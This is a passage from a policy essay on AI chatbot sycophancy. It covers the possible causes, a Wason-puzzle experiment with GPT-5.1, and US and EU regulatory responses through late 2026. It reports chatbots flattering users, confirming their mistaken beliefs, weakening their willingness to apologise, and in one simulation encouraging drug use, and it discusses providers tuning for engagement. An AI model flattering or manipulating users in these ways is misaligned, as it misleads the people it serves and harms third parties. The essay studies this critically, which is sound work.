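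| Cause | Level users choose now | Level they would choose if well informed | Effect on users | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like agreement | 60 | 60 | −1 | Loses users |
| Users mistake agreement for accuracy | 60 | 50 | +1, though it feels like −1 | Loses users |
| Training overshoots | 50 | 50 | +1 | Gains users |
| The provider wants longer conversations | 50 | 50 | +1 | Loses time spent in the app |

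If users simply like agreement, reducing sycophancy makes them worse off. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model implies that more competition would not help, and competition may increase agreement. A government would need another reason to intervene, such as harm to other people.

Quarrels provide the clearest example, because the other person in the quarrel never chose to use the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people less willing to apologise or make amends. Suppose each point of agreement costs other people 0.1. The level that is best for everyone together is then

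60 − 0.1 / (2 × 0.01) = 55.

At 55, users lose 0.25 and other people gain 0.5. Users lose almost nothing from the first small step away from their preferred level, so any real harm to others justifies some reduction. But the argument applies only where other people are harmed, so it wouldn't justify a rule about how a chatbot discusses someone's retirement savings. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, so the actual harm to relationships is uncertain.

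A second reason to intervene would be harm that users do not foresee, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot. This reason is stronger for children than for adults who have used chatbots for years and know their effects.

If users mistake agreement for accuracy, the natural remedy is to inform them. A general warning that chatbots can be sycophantic may do little, because it doesn't tell users which answers to doubt. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of Cheng and colleagues' study, said sycophantic answers affect people even when they recognise the sycophancy (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*). Publishing a measurement of how far each product shifts its answers toward the user's view might work better, because in Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, users can correct for the shift if they know how large it is.

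Tools for checking answers could also help, but they should make it as easy to check expected answers as surprising ones. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, a tool that flagged only surprising claims could strengthen the incentive to be sycophantic.

If training turns a mild preference into a strong habit, the provider can change the raters' instructions or the training objective, for example by adding a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. Users would lose little or nothing. A provider would have its own reason to do this once it could measure the problem, so the government might help most by supporting good tests. These tests would have to cover more than factual questions, or a company could pass them while its chatbot still flattered people about their quarrels.

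If a provider chooses sycophancy because it keeps people talking, better tests alone will not change its behaviour. Audits could reveal the choice, disclosure could warn customers, and liability could make the provider pay for some of the harm. Auditors would need to examine the consumer app as well as the underlying model, because Klem and Peters found large differences between the two.

Regulators can use liability without knowing whether sycophancy is accidental or deliberate, because it gives companies reason to correct both kinds. It works best when someone can trace a serious injury to particular answers, and is poorly suited to slightly worse decisions spread across millions of people. It can also make companies too cautious, because they pay for the harm their chatbots cause but receive only part of the value of the comfort and help.

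Since the cause remains uncertain, requiring companies to test their models for sycophancy and publish the results seems a better first step than limiting how much models can agree with users. The results would help a company that had made its model too agreeable by accident, and would inform users who had mistaken agreement for accuracy. Users who like an agreeable model could still choose one. This policy would help least if providers profit from agreement and users ignore the results.

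The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a firmer view of the cause in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, arguing that companies' pursuit of profit makes chatbots sycophantic and that nothing about the technology does. But he also quotes Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that users prefer sycophancy. A company that seeks profit by giving users what they like is responding to demand, and a rule against sycophancy would take away something those users like. Calling sycophancy a design decision correctly identifies who can change it, but doesn't settle whether users would welcome the change.

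### Evidence that users can be worse off

The case for intervention is stronger if sycophancy harms users by their own standards. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University show how sycophancy can mislead people who reason well and have no preference for being agreed with.

Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule they follow. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Suppose a player thinks this rule is as likely as a narrower one, "even numbers that go up by two", and suppose one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two.

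If the player suggests the narrower rule, a sycophantic chatbot offers an example that fits it, such as 8-10-12. Random even numbers would fit that rule only one time in ten, so a player who takes the example for a random one will multiply the odds of the narrower rule by ten, raising its probability from 50% to 91%. A second example raises it to 99%. The examples carry no information, because the chatbot chose them to fit the player's suggestion.

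Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all users, beliefs do not move toward the truth at all. In this example, half the players suggest the narrower rule and come to think it 91% likely. The other half suggest the broader rule and see random even numbers. One time in ten these happen to go up by two, which also raises the narrower rule to 91%, and otherwise they rule it out. The average belief in the narrower rule is therefore

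0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91 ≈ 0.50,

the same as at the start, although many individual players have become much more certain.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play the game with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, each person saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the rule was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned them to chatbots that chose the later sequences in different ways.

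| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's idea | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the player's idea | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With a fifth chatbot, instructed to validate players' thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% of players found the rule. Players did no better with the ordinary chatbot than with the one designed to confirm their ideas, and they became more confident with both. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became less sure of their wrong answers.

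More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about 25% of the random group would have found the rule. The dropouts may suggest that people find contrary evidence unpleasant, which would give a provider a reason not to show it to them.

The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can be much less informative than it could be. It doesn't show that people would do better without one, because no group played alone, and people who play Wason's game alone also tend to test examples that fit their own ideas. Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions without advice, and found that an ordinary chatbot improved accuracy. Wason's puzzle is also abstract, and the typical player in the experiment spent only about five minutes on it.

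Deliberate contradiction helped much less than random examples did, and its advantage over deliberate confirmation was not statistically significant. This may be because a contrary example can suggest another wrong rule. In the researchers' illustration, 2-8-14 contradicts "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps". The random examples worked because they did not depend on what the player believed. A policy that made chatbots disagree more often could therefore fail to fix the problem.

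### The case for leaving the choice to users

Adults may reasonably want a supportive assistant. Someone who has just lost a job may want encouragement in the evening and criticism of a new business plan the next morning. Noshin and colleagues found that people coping with trauma or isolation said on Reddit that affirmation helped them. If these users know what they are getting and it harms nobody else, the usual argument for consumer choice applies.

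Requiring chatbots to disagree would also produce mistakes. Suppose that users are right in 80 of every 100 claims, and a chatbot correctly judges 90% of both the right claims and the wrong ones. It will challenge 18 of the 20 wrong claims, but also 8 of the 80 right ones, so nearly a third of its objections will be mistaken. A company penalized only for unwarranted agreement would have reason to make its chatbot object even more often, which could make it less accurate as well as less pleasant.

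Personal advice is a harder problem because it often has no agreed answer. If a chatbot tells a user that leaving a marriage was the right decision, someone has to judge whether this is flattery or fair support. Ownership limits never forced regulators to make such judgements, since they restricted who could own a newspaper or station without dictating what it said. Similar limits on AI companies would probably do little about sycophancy, so regulators have more reason to regulate the answers themselves.

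In the United States, such rules could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Whether it covers chatbot output is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the company's chatbot as protected speech. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, but settlements don't resolve the constitutional question.

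Rules about testing and training are easier to defend than rules about which side a chatbot must take. For instance, a regulator could require a company to measure whether its chatbot agrees with both people when each describes the same quarrel, without deciding who was right. Requirements to publish the results might still face free speech challenges, but they would let the company decide what its chatbot says.

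### The law in late 2026

No major law in force in the United States or the European Union specifically addresses sycophancy. Regulators have approached it through consumer protection, child safety and rules against manipulation, and each approach rests on an assumption about what causes it.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, began by voting 3–0 to order seven companies to report on their companion chatbots. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers programs that simulate human conversation to offer emotional support, advice or entertainment, a definition broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots.

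The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, what they have done to make conversations longer or more frequent, and which design choices they made to compete. These questions presuppose a supply-side cause, the pursuit of engagement. The FTC also asked for internal research, including A/B tests, and for the safety measures companies considered but rejected. These records could help show whether a company knowingly chose a more agreeable product. Outsiders may learn little about individual companies, though, because the FTC said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

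A coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break existing laws on defective products, failure to warn users and unfair business practices (Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026.

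The attorneys general explained sycophancy both as an accident of training and as a choice by the provider. They first blamed preference training, which they said can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Elsewhere they called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's choices, and linked these patterns to efforts to keep users.

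Their demands for rater training and tests before release would help with accidents. They also asked for outside audits and a separation between revenue goals and safety decisions, which are aimed at deliberate choices. Another demand, a permanent warning on the screen where users type, is based on the assumption that users trust the answers too much. The warning would look the same beside good and sycophantic answers, so it is probably one of the weaker proposals.

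California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human when a reasonable person might think otherwise. It also requires procedures for conversations about suicide and regular reminders for minors to take breaks. New York's law has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to remind all users that they are not talking to a person. Both laws are designed for users who may misunderstand what the chatbot is or be especially vulnerable, but a user can know that a chatbot is a machine and still trust its flattery.

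SB 243 also lets people sue companies directly, which Mills notes they can do without waiting for a regulator to act. Lawsuits give companies a financial reason to prevent the harms the law covers, whether those harms come from a deliberate choice or an accident of training.

California's legislature came closer to regulating sycophancy in 2025 with another bill, AB 1064. Among other things, it would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern that it could end up keeping minors from using chatbots altogether. The bill would have held the provider responsible even if children enjoyed the validation and the provider had never intended it.

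The FTC returned to AI answers in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on political slant (FTC, 2026). Under the proposal, companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC presumes here that slant comes from supply, as when an owner imposes a political view. The proposal therefore fits xAI's changes to Grok's political instructions better than it fits a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

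The legal theory behind the FTC's proposal could extend beyond ideology, the only subject of the agency's announcement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as focusing on systems that pursue undisclosed objectives different from those users reasonably expect. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise daily use while advertising it as an objective adviser might fit that description. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed supports telling consumers about such hidden objectives but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach.

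Companies could comply by disclosing their objectives. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), they would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. Disclosure could help users who mistake agreement for accuracy, but it would not reduce sycophancy toward users who like agreement or protect the people those users quarrel with.

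The proposal also raises the question of who decides what is accurate. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a public comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examine what federal involvement in that decision would mean for innovation and free expression. A similar rule against sycophancy would be even more difficult, because many of the answers it would cover are moral judgements that no one can check.

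State laws may not last in their present form. The FTC argued in its proposal that federal law overrides conflicting state AI rules, and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override the states' "patchwork" of AI rules if Congress adopted it.

In September 2026, news outlets reported a wider FTC investigation, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links to growing concern that AI could seriously harm people. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to comment further, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* (2026), so it is unclear whether the investigation covers sycophancy.

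Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. It comes closest to treating sycophancy as a supply-side problem, because it targets the techniques a system uses rather than what users want.

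A chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users' drug use, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, might fall under this ban. The ban would usually be hard to apply to ordinary sycophancy, because a regulator would have to show that the chatbot seriously impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That is difficult when the chatbot has only encouraged what the user was already inclined to do.
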